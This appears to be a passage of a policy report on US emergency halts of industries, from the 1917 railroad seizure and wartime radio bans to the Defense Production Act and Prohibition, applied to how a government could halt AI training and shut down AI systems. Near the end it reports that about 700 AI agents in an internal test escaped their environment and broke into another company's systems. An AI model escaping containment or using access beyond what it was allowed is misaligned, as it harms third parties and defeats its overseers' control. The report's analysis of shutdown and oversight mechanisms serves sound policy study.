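The railroads knew within days of their seizure in 1917 that they could expect a guaranteed income. The airlines grounded their planes before anyone had promised them payment, so the later aid doesn't explain why they obeyed. But it did remove a reason for them to fight the order afterwards. Being few, well known and essential to travel helped the airlines get the aid, as did the public's view of them as victims of the attacks. Congress might be less generous to an AI company if people blamed the company for the danger.

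### Grounding one aircraft type: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European regulator followed on March 12. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it reversed its position on March 13, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the main regulators to act, but it still acted before investigators had established a cause. Its emergency order took effect immediately, though planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

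The order set no end date. The FAA lifted it on November 18, 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the agency reviewed the design again. Each aircraft needed repairs before it could carry passengers, and pilots needed new training. The FAA had used the same approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires until operators modified the battery system.

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, while the 2001 shutdown of all flights lasted two days. The grounding could last longer partly because it affected fewer than 400 planes worldwide, and airlines could use other aircraft on many routes. Boeing also paid its customers billions of dollars in compensation, so the airlines did not need another rescue from Congress. In 2001 the FAA could not tell which flights were dangerous, so it had to stop them all, and each day of the shutdown harmed the whole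 country.

The condition for returning to service was also clearer in 2019, because engineers could identify the faulty software, change it and test the result. In 2001 the FAA could not prove that no more hijackers were waiting, so it reopened airports once they had met a list of security measures. A government that traced a danger to one AI model could copy the narrower 2019 order and leave other models running. But developers often cannot find the part of a model that causes a dangerous behaviour, so showing that a repair had worked might be much harder.

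## Ordering companies to produce: the Defense Production Act in COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies could not make enough ventilators, masks and vaccines. From March 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first. A president who wanted to halt AI would probably consider the Act early on, because it covers almost any industry and applies in peacetime. It also gives the government some power to stop work, but mainly to relieve shortages.

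### Contracts, money and information

The requisition power is gone, but three titles of the Act remain in force. Title I authorizes priority-rated orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who may have them and for what purpose.

Title III provides money, mostly through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *COVID-19* (2021) that these incentives reduce a company's risk in building new capacity. They can also support non-military goods. In October 2026, for example, the administration offered up to $150 million to expand fuel production and storage at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

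Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. It also gives limited protection from antitrust law to competitors that make voluntary agreements to prepare for an emergency. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump made a finding in those words on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Such protection could have helped the railroads in 1917, when the Attorney General would not rule out antitrust action against them if they pooled their traffic. AI companies that wanted to pause together might seek the same protection, though an agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign.

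The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. An AI system that could disable power stations would therefore fall under the Act more easily than one that threatened people's jobs.

### One order, three companies

If the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) puts a priority rating on a contract for ventilators, the manufacturer must pass the rating on when it orders circuit boards. The board maker then passes the rating on to its chip supplier, which may never have dealt with the government.

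The chip supplier makes 600 chips a week and has promised 500 of this week's chips to a carmaker. The ventilator order needs 400. The supplier must ship those 400 first, so the carmaker gets 200 this week and has to wait for the other 300. A rating matters only when a company cannot meet all its delivery dates. If the supplier could make 900 chips a week, both customers would get everything on time with or without the rating.

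Companies often welcome a rating because it gives their own purchases priority with suppliers. The companies GAO consulted generally said the Act had given them timely access to raw materials and helped them expand faster than they could have alone. GAO consulted a small group that had received awards under the Act, so their answers are weak evidence of how an unwilling company would behave.

The Commerce Department's rules also normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. But the department can override both exceptions (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

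### Penalties, and protection for companies that obey

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A developer taking in $100 million a day would earn $10,000 in about nine seconds, so only the prison term would worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt, and a judge could set penalties large enough to matter, as in the coal cases.

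The Act also protects companies that comply. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the example above, the carmaker could not win damages from the chip supplier for the late delivery.

If an order under the Act suddenly took an AI model offline, customers might sue its developer for breach of contract, and section 707 would give the developer a strong defence. The section would not entitle the developer to compensation for its own losses. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory contracts and later paid to settle veterans' claims. The Court read section 707 as a defence against lawsuits, not as a promise of repayment.

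### General Motors and 3M

On March 27, 2020, Trump directed the health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts and give them priority. The company was already preparing to build ventilators at a factory in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer that had a working design. On April 8, the Department of Health and Human Services announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 machines, or about $16,300 each, with delivery by the end of August. General Motors finished them on schedule.

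The order may have sped up the contract talks, and the rating helped with suppliers. But General Motors had started before Trump acted, so the case is weak evidence that the Act can force an unwilling company to make something.

The dispute with 3M was more serious because the government wanted the company to stop some of its exports. On April 2, Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to use the Act to get N95 respirators from 3M. The next day, 3M said the administration had also asked it to stop exporting respirators from the United States to Canada and Latin America. It warned that stopping would have serious humanitarian consequences and could lead other countries to retaliate, leaving Americans with fewer respirators overall.

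On April 6 the two sides announced a deal under which 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factories in China, and could keep supplying Canada and Latin America. The government got far more respirators by bargaining than it could have gained by blocking those exports, because the imports came from production capacity it did not control.

FEMA did restrict exports more generally that month, issuing a rule under the Act's allocation power that required its approval to export certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, buy them or send them to American users. The rule made exceptions, but it shows that Title I can support a prohibition when goods are scarce.

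### What GAO could count

GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) identified 43 contracts and agreements as of September 2020, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies had used priority ratings or paid to expand production of medical supplies. Officials told GAO that companies had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators and 166.5 million respirators ordered under rated contracts. General Motors made about a sixth of those ventilators.

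A year later, GAO counted 73 rated contracts and orders, 60 projects to expand production, and one voluntary agreement. By then the ratings covered more than 800 million N95 respirators. These figures do not show how many of the goods would have arrived anyway. Some of the companies already wanted to produce more, and the government was paying them to do so.

The government was also slow to keep a reliable record of what it had ordered. The law did not require agencies to report their use of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. FEMA announced rated orders to 3M on April 14, 2020, but the four orders are dated April 16, 21 and 28 in the federal contract database. GAO recommended guidance that would let the public see which contracts were rated. In July 2021, more than a year after the first orders, the White House budget office set up a page to collect the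 information.

HHS had little experience with the Act before the pandemic and later set up an office to review requests for ratings. In 2008, GAO had recommended that agencies consider approving programmes and rating contracts in advance for emergency supplies. An AI halt would require more preparation, because officials would need to track thousands of chips and copies of models whose owners might not want the government to find them.

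### The meat-plant order

By late April 2020, outbreaks among workers had closed or slowed many slaughterhouses and meatpacking plants. On April 28, Trump issued Executive Order 13917. *Trump signs executive order to keep meat processing plants open* (Faulders, 2020) described the order as compelling the plants to stay open, and many people understood it that way.

The order's text did less than that. In the White House's *Executive Order on Delegating Authority Under the DPA* (2020), Trump said it was important that processors "continue operating and fulfilling orders", and gave the Secretary of Agriculture his Title I powers over food. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* says the Secretary could then issue orders to companies and seek to enforce them. A legal analysis on JD Supra, *President Trump Issues Executive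 Order*, likewise said the order let the government prioritise meat production "should it wish to do so".

The Secretary does not appear to have issued the plants a binding order under Title I, though they faced strong political pressure and the threat of further action. On May 5 the Department of Agriculture published letters telling plants to stay open or reopen under federal health guidance, but it never specified which power under the Act it was using. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department also did not say whether the federal guidance replaced stricter state rules.

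The meat industry had asked for this compulsion, partly because section 707 might protect a company that was obeying the government. Trump said the order would remove a "legal roadblock", and Law360's *Trump Keeps 'Critical' Meatpacking Plants Open* (2020) reported that it was meant to ease the companies' worries about liability. A House subcommittee later found that meat companies had lobbied for the order and that Tyson Foods' lawyers had prepared a draft.

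The workers bore most of the risk. The same subcommittee found that at least 59,000 workers at five large meat companies caught COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 died. These figures do not measure the order's effect, because many of the workers fell ill before it and some plants would have reopened without it. The order also could not make sick or frightened people come to work, because Title I of the Act allows the government to compel a company to perform a contract but not to compel its employees to work.

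Families of workers who had died after outbreaks at Tyson's plant in Waterloo, Iowa, sued the company in state court. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a law for people who act under the direction of federal officers, arguing that the government had told it to keep operating. In December 2021 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods*, because belonging to an industry that the government called critical did not make Tyson a federal agent, and because the executive order came after most of the events in the lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in a Texas case in 2022, because federal officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but never ordered it to.

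Neither court decided how far section 707 would protect a company that had received an actual order. Even so, an AI developer should not assume that an official's request to switch off a model gives it legal protection. It would be much safer with a written order that cites the legal authority for it.

### Asking AI developers for information

President Biden used the Act on AI companies in a milder way. Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, relied on Title VII to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

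The order initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Clusters rarely reach full speed, so officials would usually have at least a couple of weeks to notice a training run.

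In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had criticised the reporting rule as overreach.

A reporting rule cannot stop a training run, but officials would struggle to enforce a halt without knowing who is training what, and where. Revoking the order did not repeal Title VII, so another president could demand similar reports without a new law. The reports would still depend on developers telling the truth, and the maximum fine for withholding information is only $10,000.

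### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Trump administration later threatened to use the Act's much stronger Title I power against an AI company. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept those terms or face an order under the Act.

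Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three demands the government might make. The easiest to defend is priority, which was not in dispute. It means the Pentagon gets the same service as other customers but gets it first.

The Pentagon might also demand Claude without the contract's restrictions. Its lawyers could argue that this was the same product on different terms, because the model weights were the same. The Act lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary, which sounds broad enough to cover terms of use. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government, but that neither side was certain to win.

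Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to justify, because the result would look much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, accepts that federal agencies have claimed the power to order products a company does not normally make. But he argues that Congress would have granted that power clearly if it had meant to. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, although courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

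Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Pentagon would have had a better statute, since the FBI was relying on a general law about court procedure. But the case suggests that judges may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats its own product. On retraining, Anthropic had the stronger case, especially after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs.

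The threat was also hard to reconcile with another, Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because an order under the Act would have meant that the Pentagon could not do without the company. Shortly before the deadline, Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and after the deadline Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

No court therefore decided how far Title I applies to an AI company. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey any formal order under protest, because disobeying would carry criminal penalties, and to ask a judge within days to block it. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was frightening enough. The threat did not make Anthropic comply, although other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

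### Could the Act stop an AI system?

The government could use priority-rated orders to crowd out a training run. If a developer had 100,000 chips and the Pentagon placed a rated order for work that needed 70,000 of them, only 30,000 would be left for everything else. But the government would need to pay for that work and have some use for it. The chips would also keep running, so this would be a poor way to stop a dangerous model already in use.

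The allocation power is more promising. Under Commerce Department regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using particular materials or facilities. A directive could in principle prohibit a data centre's owner from using its chips for AI training. During the Korean War, the government used allocations to divide aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. Baker found that the government had barely used the power since.

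The gold mine closure of 1942 is the best precedent for this approach. The War Production Board relied on allocation wording that closely resembles Title I's, and the Supreme Court later accepted that the board could close mines to free resources for the war. A president could similarly declare that computing power was scarce and that the armed forces needed the chips a company was using for training.

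That argument has to be true, or at least believable. The regulations generally reserve allocations for shortages that priority ratings cannot solve or can solve only by severely disrupting the economy. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. If the government really issued the order because a model might help people attack power stations, moving its chips to other work would be a side effect. Leaving the chips idle would be even harder to justify, because idle chips do not relieve a shortage.

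The president's lawyers would answer that Congress let him allocate facilities on whatever conditions he thought necessary for the national defence, which includes protecting power stations. The words allow that reading, but it would turn a law about supplying the country into a general power to ban products, and no president has used the law that way in more than 75 years. A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order that sent scarce chips to identified defence work for a few months than a ban on AI training when there was no competing need for the chips.

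### A law due to expire on December 11

Most of the Act has an expiry date. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them and, in the annual defence law that December, moved their expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump signed a stopgap law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and Section 2004 of that law moved the date to December 11, so the Act remains in force for now.

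On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that talks were progressing but major disagreements over military funding remained. The package would be an obvious place for another extension, since Congress used both kinds of bill for the last two extensions.

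If the Act lapsed, the president could no longer use it to issue new rated orders, allocate materials or demand information. Section 707 and the provisions on voluntary agreements have no expiry date, so companies would still be protected for having obeyed earlier orders, and AI developers could still seek an antitrust defence for a joint pause.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. It would require a declared emergency before the president could use Title I, but this might not restrain him much, because he can declare a national emergency himself. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service.

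Another change in the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would matter more for a halt. It would bar the president from using Title I to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year, though he could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. He could therefore use Title I to control the distribution of AI chips for about 18 months at most before he needed a new law.

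The bill had no Senate companion in August. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would add the same one-year limit to the annual defence bill.

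## Why some industry-wide halts can be enforced and others cannot

A valid order is of little use if the government cannot find the people who disobey it. When the government ordered planes to land in 2001, nearly every pilot complied within hours. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, had a firmer legal basis than any emergency order because it was part of the Constitution, yet illegal producers supplied the country for almost fourteen years.

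Five conditions explain much of the difference. A halt is easier to enforce if:

- few people or companies have to stop, so that officials can name them all, as with the licensed banks of 1933, or can punish one organisation for many people, as when a court fined the miners' union;
- outsiders can see whether the activity is going on;
- everyone involved depends on an intermediary that can refuse to serve them, as pilots depend on air traffic control;
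- the activity has a safe state to stop in;
- nobody can easily restart it somewhere else.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a grounded aircraft or a closed bank is not dangerous, but a halted chemical plant can be. Perez explains that cutting the power suddenly may release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. US federal law therefore requires a court that halts work at a plant because of an imminent danger to allow time for a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner".

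People's willingness to obey also matters, but the government needs less of it when the five conditions hold, because officials can find and stop the few who refuse.

### Silencing amateur radio in 1917

Under the Radio Act of 1912, anyone who transmitted needed a federal licence, so the government already had a list of lawful operators when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. The closing order, reprinted in QST's *WAR!* (1917), required amateurs to shut their stations immediately, lower their aerials to the ground, disconnect their equipment and confirm in writing that they had complied. Officials would investigate those who did not.

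It was easy to see from the street whether a station had lowered its aerial. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a radio history, reports that the local radio club in Baltimore helped "sealing parties" close more than 235 stations, some while their owners were away. In Buffalo, sheriff's deputies and police had closed more than 300 by mid-April. But the Baltimore club reported that officials had not yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still operating.

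A few amateurs went on transmitting under call signs they had agreed on privately. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes how the Navy caught them. When an operator at a listening post heard a strange signal, three direction-finding stations each measured the direction it came from. Plotted on a map, the three bearings crossed within about a mile of the transmitter. Investigators then drove to the neighbourhood, looked for suspicious wires and confiscated the equipment. The Navy publicised these cases, and Boucheron says that very few amateurs defied the order.

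The order also covered receivers, which were much harder to find because a person who only listens sends out no message to trace, and the 1912 law had not required a licence for listening. CTA's *The Day Radio Died* puts the number of receivers at around 125,000. In the Bronx, two young engineers ran a fine wire under the cornices of two apartment houses and logged stations in France, Germany and Italy. They were discovered when an electrician repairing the doorbells happened to touch the wire.

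Nobody knows how many other people listened in secret. But the same order applied to transmitters and receivers in the same country during the same war, so the difference is good evidence that visibility itself matters.

The Navy also had to decide what counted as stopping. Amateurs suggested experimenting with a "phantom antenna", which absorbs a signal instead of broadcasting it. A naval officer replied that all radiotelegraph experiments had to stop, although people could still use the same components for other purposes, such as medical equipment. A ban on AI training would need a similar line between forbidden work and ordinary computing on the same chips.

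Radio amateurs did not get their operating privileges back until November 1919, a year after the armistice, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*. *The Wayback Machine*, a hobbyist history, recounts that the Navy lifted the transmitting ban only after a joint resolution in Congress demanded it.

### The second radio ban

The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suspended amateur radio again, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *FCC Suspends All Amateur Radio Use During Wartime*. This time, amateurs could still operate stations authorised for defence, under military control, and other amateurs were to keep their equipment ready instead of dismantling it, according to bulletins reproduced in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*.

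The ban also covered many more people. The Federal Radio Commission (1932), the FCC's predecessor, had counted 30,374 amateur stations nine years before the ban, compared with 5,719 licensed operators in 1920. With so many working transmitters in private homes, the government relied more on detection.

The FCC's Radio Intelligence Division had the job of tracing radio signals to their source. Its head, Sterling, writes in *The U.S. Hunt for Axis Agent Radios* that it had twelve main monitoring stations, about sixty smaller posts and about ninety mobile units. In an average month, staff took some 6,000 bearings and used them to locate more than 800 signals. At close range, an investigator could find the room a signal came from with a meter that fitted in the palm of a hand.

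Time reported during the war that the division had discovered and closed 361 illegal stations since July 1940. *FCC Radio Intelligence Division* (2019) gives a figure of more than 9,000 "cases of unlicensed and subversive transmitters" between 1940 and 1944. The two figures probably cover different things, because many investigations ended without the division closing a station. The FCC told Attorney General Biddle in a letter that it had identified hundreds of signals on the West Coast that the Army, the Navy and others had reported as suspicious. Even if all 361 closed stations had belonged to amateurs, they would have equalled only about 1 percent of the number of amateur stations in 1932.

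Sterling also says that, as far as the division could discover, enemy agents tried only twice to set up radio links from the United States and never got a message through. This is weaker evidence than the number of closed stations, because the division could not count transmissions it had missed. German agents whom the FBI caught later were using secret ink or other methods. The closing of radio had pushed some of them to methods the FCC could not monitor.

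Amateurs began returning to the air on November 15, 1945, on two bands, according to RF Cafe.

### Prohibition and the kitchen still

From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. The government could close the established industry because breweries and distilleries were large, well known and already on the tax rolls. About 1,300 breweries made full-strength beer in 1916, and ten years later none did so legally, according to the historian Jack Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). The number of distilleries fell by 85 percent.

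Production then moved to places that met almost none of the five conditions. People could make alcohol from sugar, corn or grapes with simple equipment in a kitchen or barn. They didn't need a licence or depend on a single supplier, and their customers didn't want to report them. The law let households make cider and fruit juice for their own use, which made home winemaking hard to prosecute. If agents destroyed a still, its owner could buy or build another. Smugglers also brought in alcohol from Canada and by sea.

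The federal government began with only about 1,500 enforcement agents. Even so, they and their successors seized an enormous amount of equipment:

| Year | Illegal distilleries, stills and related equipment seized |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 95,933 |
| 1925 | 172,537 |
| 1930 | 282,122 |

Annual arrests connected with these seizures rose from 34,175 in 1921 to 75,307 in 1928. Some of the increase must reflect greater government effort, but if the activity had been dying out, agents would eventually have found less to seize. By contrast, Time reported that the Radio Intelligence Division had very little left to do after about three years.

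Prohibition reduced drinking. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level and then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. The harm from alcohol grows with the number of people who drink, so a partial reduction can still be valuable. A partial reduction would be worth much less against an AI system that could cause a disaster if a single operator kept it running.

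Public attitudes and incentives also differed. Many amateurs supported the war and joined the armed forces, while many drinkers thought Prohibition was wrong, and bootleggers could make large profits. The five conditions therefore cannot explain the whole contrast between radio and alcohol. But the secret receivers of 1917 show that an invisible activity was hard to police even when the cause was popular.

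### Chip factories and large training sites

Training the most advanced AI models is currently much more like running a commercial brewery than a kitchen still. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. The paper examines how governments could lose the ability to halt the development of more powerful AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt.

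Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their worldwide sample, and China about 15 percent. The largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of electricity, as much as a city. A site that large would be very hard to hide, and a company that lost access to it would struggle to find a replacement. The company could also stop a training run safely, since developers save copies of a model during training.

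The weak point in enforcing an AI halt is that officials can find a large data centre but may not be able to tell whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Barnett thinks monitoring methods that can distinguish the two need to advance well beyond prototypes. Until they do, the surest check is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would also stop lawful work, which would make the halt more expensive and probably less popular.

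Governments could act even earlier, at the chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips is feasible because the factories are few, expensive and fragile. Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity data to check that a factory had closed. According to the paper, the technology for this, and for tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, already exists. The paper rates chips that report their own location, and the monitoring of consumer computers, much lower.

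An American order could not close most of these factories, because many of the most advanced are in Taiwan. The United States would need foreign governments or the factories' suppliers to cooperate. A production halt would also leave existing chips in use, just as the gold mines could keep operating with the machinery they already had. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow about tenfold in two years, so delaying a halt would leave many more chips in use.

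Improvements in training methods also make a halt harder to enforce. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years, developers could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the low end of that range, or about 28 at the high end.

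The range is too wide to predict how long a limit on large training runs would keep working. After two years at the slower rate, officials would still be looking for large data centres, but at the faster rate they might have to search ordinary offices. Barnett therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would also need limits on research into better training methods, and perhaps on methods for training one model across several sites. Those limits would be much harder to police, though he notes that relatively few researchers can currently advance the most capable systems.

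### Hosted models and divided control

A model that runs in the cloud depends on several companies that could cut it off. This makes a halt easier to enforce if one of them can stop the model entirely, but often each controls only part of the system.

Perez compares this with a railway, where a passenger who sees danger can pull the alarm, but the driver has to stop the train and the controllers have to deal with the trains behind it. He calls this a networked stop. It works because everyone follows rules about who acts on which signal, and because the controllers can see the whole line.

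AI agents need what Perez calls a distributed stop. The developer controls the model, the company using it controls its tasks, and a cloud provider controls the computers. Each can stop the part it controls, but none can necessarily stop the whole system, and no law puts one of them in charge. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly reports that the strongest systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers.

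Companies still have practical ways to intervene. A model only produces output, and ordinary software has to turn that output into action. Perez points out that people can stop that software by conventional means such as closing its accounts or cutting its connections. The difficulty is ensuring that whoever controls these knows about the danger and has the authority to act.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 700 AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but only OpenAI could have shut the agents down at their source, and it did not yet know that they were responsible. According to Axios, OpenAI has since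 overhauled its response system and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different companies coded each case independently, using rules he had set in advance. They recorded whether anyone had stopped the system and, if not, whether a stop was possible and what was missing. No one stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept.

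The 80 percent figure is not a failure rate for attempts to halt AI, because the database collects harms and so probably leaves out many cases in which someone intervened early enough to prevent one. It also includes deepfakes and frauds, which may have done their damage before anybody noticed. Both coders were language models, which could have made the same mistakes.

When an AI system caused informational, economic or social harm, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to do so. When a system caused physical harm or acted on its own, the technical means of stopping it were usually missing. A new emergency statute could help with the lack of authority, but it would solve the lack of technical means only if it also required companies to build and maintain ways to stop their systems.

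Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. This may be because self-driving cars and robots have identifiable operators and cause visible damage, whereas biased scores and fake videos may not.

The law has done little to fill either gap. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

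### Cutting off the electricity

Every data centre needs power, so the electricity company looks like the ideal intermediary. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". They place it last in a series of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who would have to act |
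|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | The developer or the company using the system |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the system and revoke its access | The developer or cloud provider |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator |
| 5. Order network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and hosting companies |
| 6. Cut grid power to the site | The utility, grid operator or government |

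Much of the problem is legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies refuse to act, the realistic route is the courts. A judge might eventually order a disconnection, but perhaps too late to contain the AI system.

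Even a prompt order might not stop the computers, because large data centres have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported that the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave in July 2026 so that homes would have more power for air conditioning. A halt would therefore also need someone to turn off the generators, which probably means getting the operator's cooperation or sending officials to the site.

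The FCC's radio hunters once planned a more limited use of the power supply. In December 1941 they traced an illegal transmitter to the German embassy in Washington but could not tell which of two buildings it was in. They arranged with the FBI and the local electric company to cut power to each building in turn the next time the station came on the air. The State Department feared for American diplomats still in Germany, so officials set up equipment to jam the signal instead. The plan shows how quickly a utility can help when it is willing and the country is at war. But the engineers had already traced the transmitter to the embassy, and locating an AI system may be the hardest part of shutting it down.

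Colgan and colleagues designed their main scenario to be serious but short of a national catastrophe, because in a catastrophe officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In the scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model, runs it in rented data centre space and loses control of it. The model's original developer controls neither the adapted version nor the computers it runs on. Cutting the power might still be worthwhile if officials knew where the system was, but disconnecting one building would not be enough if the system could quickly resume elsewhere.

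### Downloaded weights

A halt is much harder to enforce once people have downloaded a model than while it is being trained. A large and unknown number of people could run the model without the developer's permission, and they can restart from another copy. Barnett says the leading open-weight models are around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. He also calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, so a company could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove it.

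Running a downloaded model in private, like listening to the radio in 1917, leaves little for outsiders to notice. Serving it to millions of customers is easier to detect, because it takes many more chips and usually a data centre. A government could therefore reduce widespread commercial use without eliminating private use. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the danger comes from widespread use or from any single user.

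During Prohibition, households could keep making alcohol from ordinary ingredients, but a household cannot train a new leading AI model. Halting large training runs would therefore limit how capable future downloadable models could become, even though it could not recall existing ones.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months. If the government withdrew a hosted model because of its hacking ability, a comparable model could therefore soon be free to download, unless officials had also stopped that model's developer, which might well be in China, from training or releasing it.

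### Foreign operators

An American order does not directly bind a foreign developer using computers abroad. The Federal Communications Commission's Radio Intelligence Division faced the same limit in World War II. It could hear German agents in Brazil from stations in the United States, but needed the Brazilian authorities to act against them. In 1942 the division sent staff and direction finders to Brazil and helped round up 200 spies, according to Time.

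An AI halt would require the United States and China to be able to check each other's compliance. Barnett thinks a halt could be built around an agreement between the two, with each bringing in its allies. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. But neither country may want foreign inspectors in military data centres, and smuggled chips may not appear in any official record. Each side would need confidence that the other's undeclared chips were too few for a dangerous training run.

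A unilateral American halt could still slow progress because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States. But it would give foreign developers time to catch up, and American companies would cite this as a reason to end the halt.

### Acting while there are few developers

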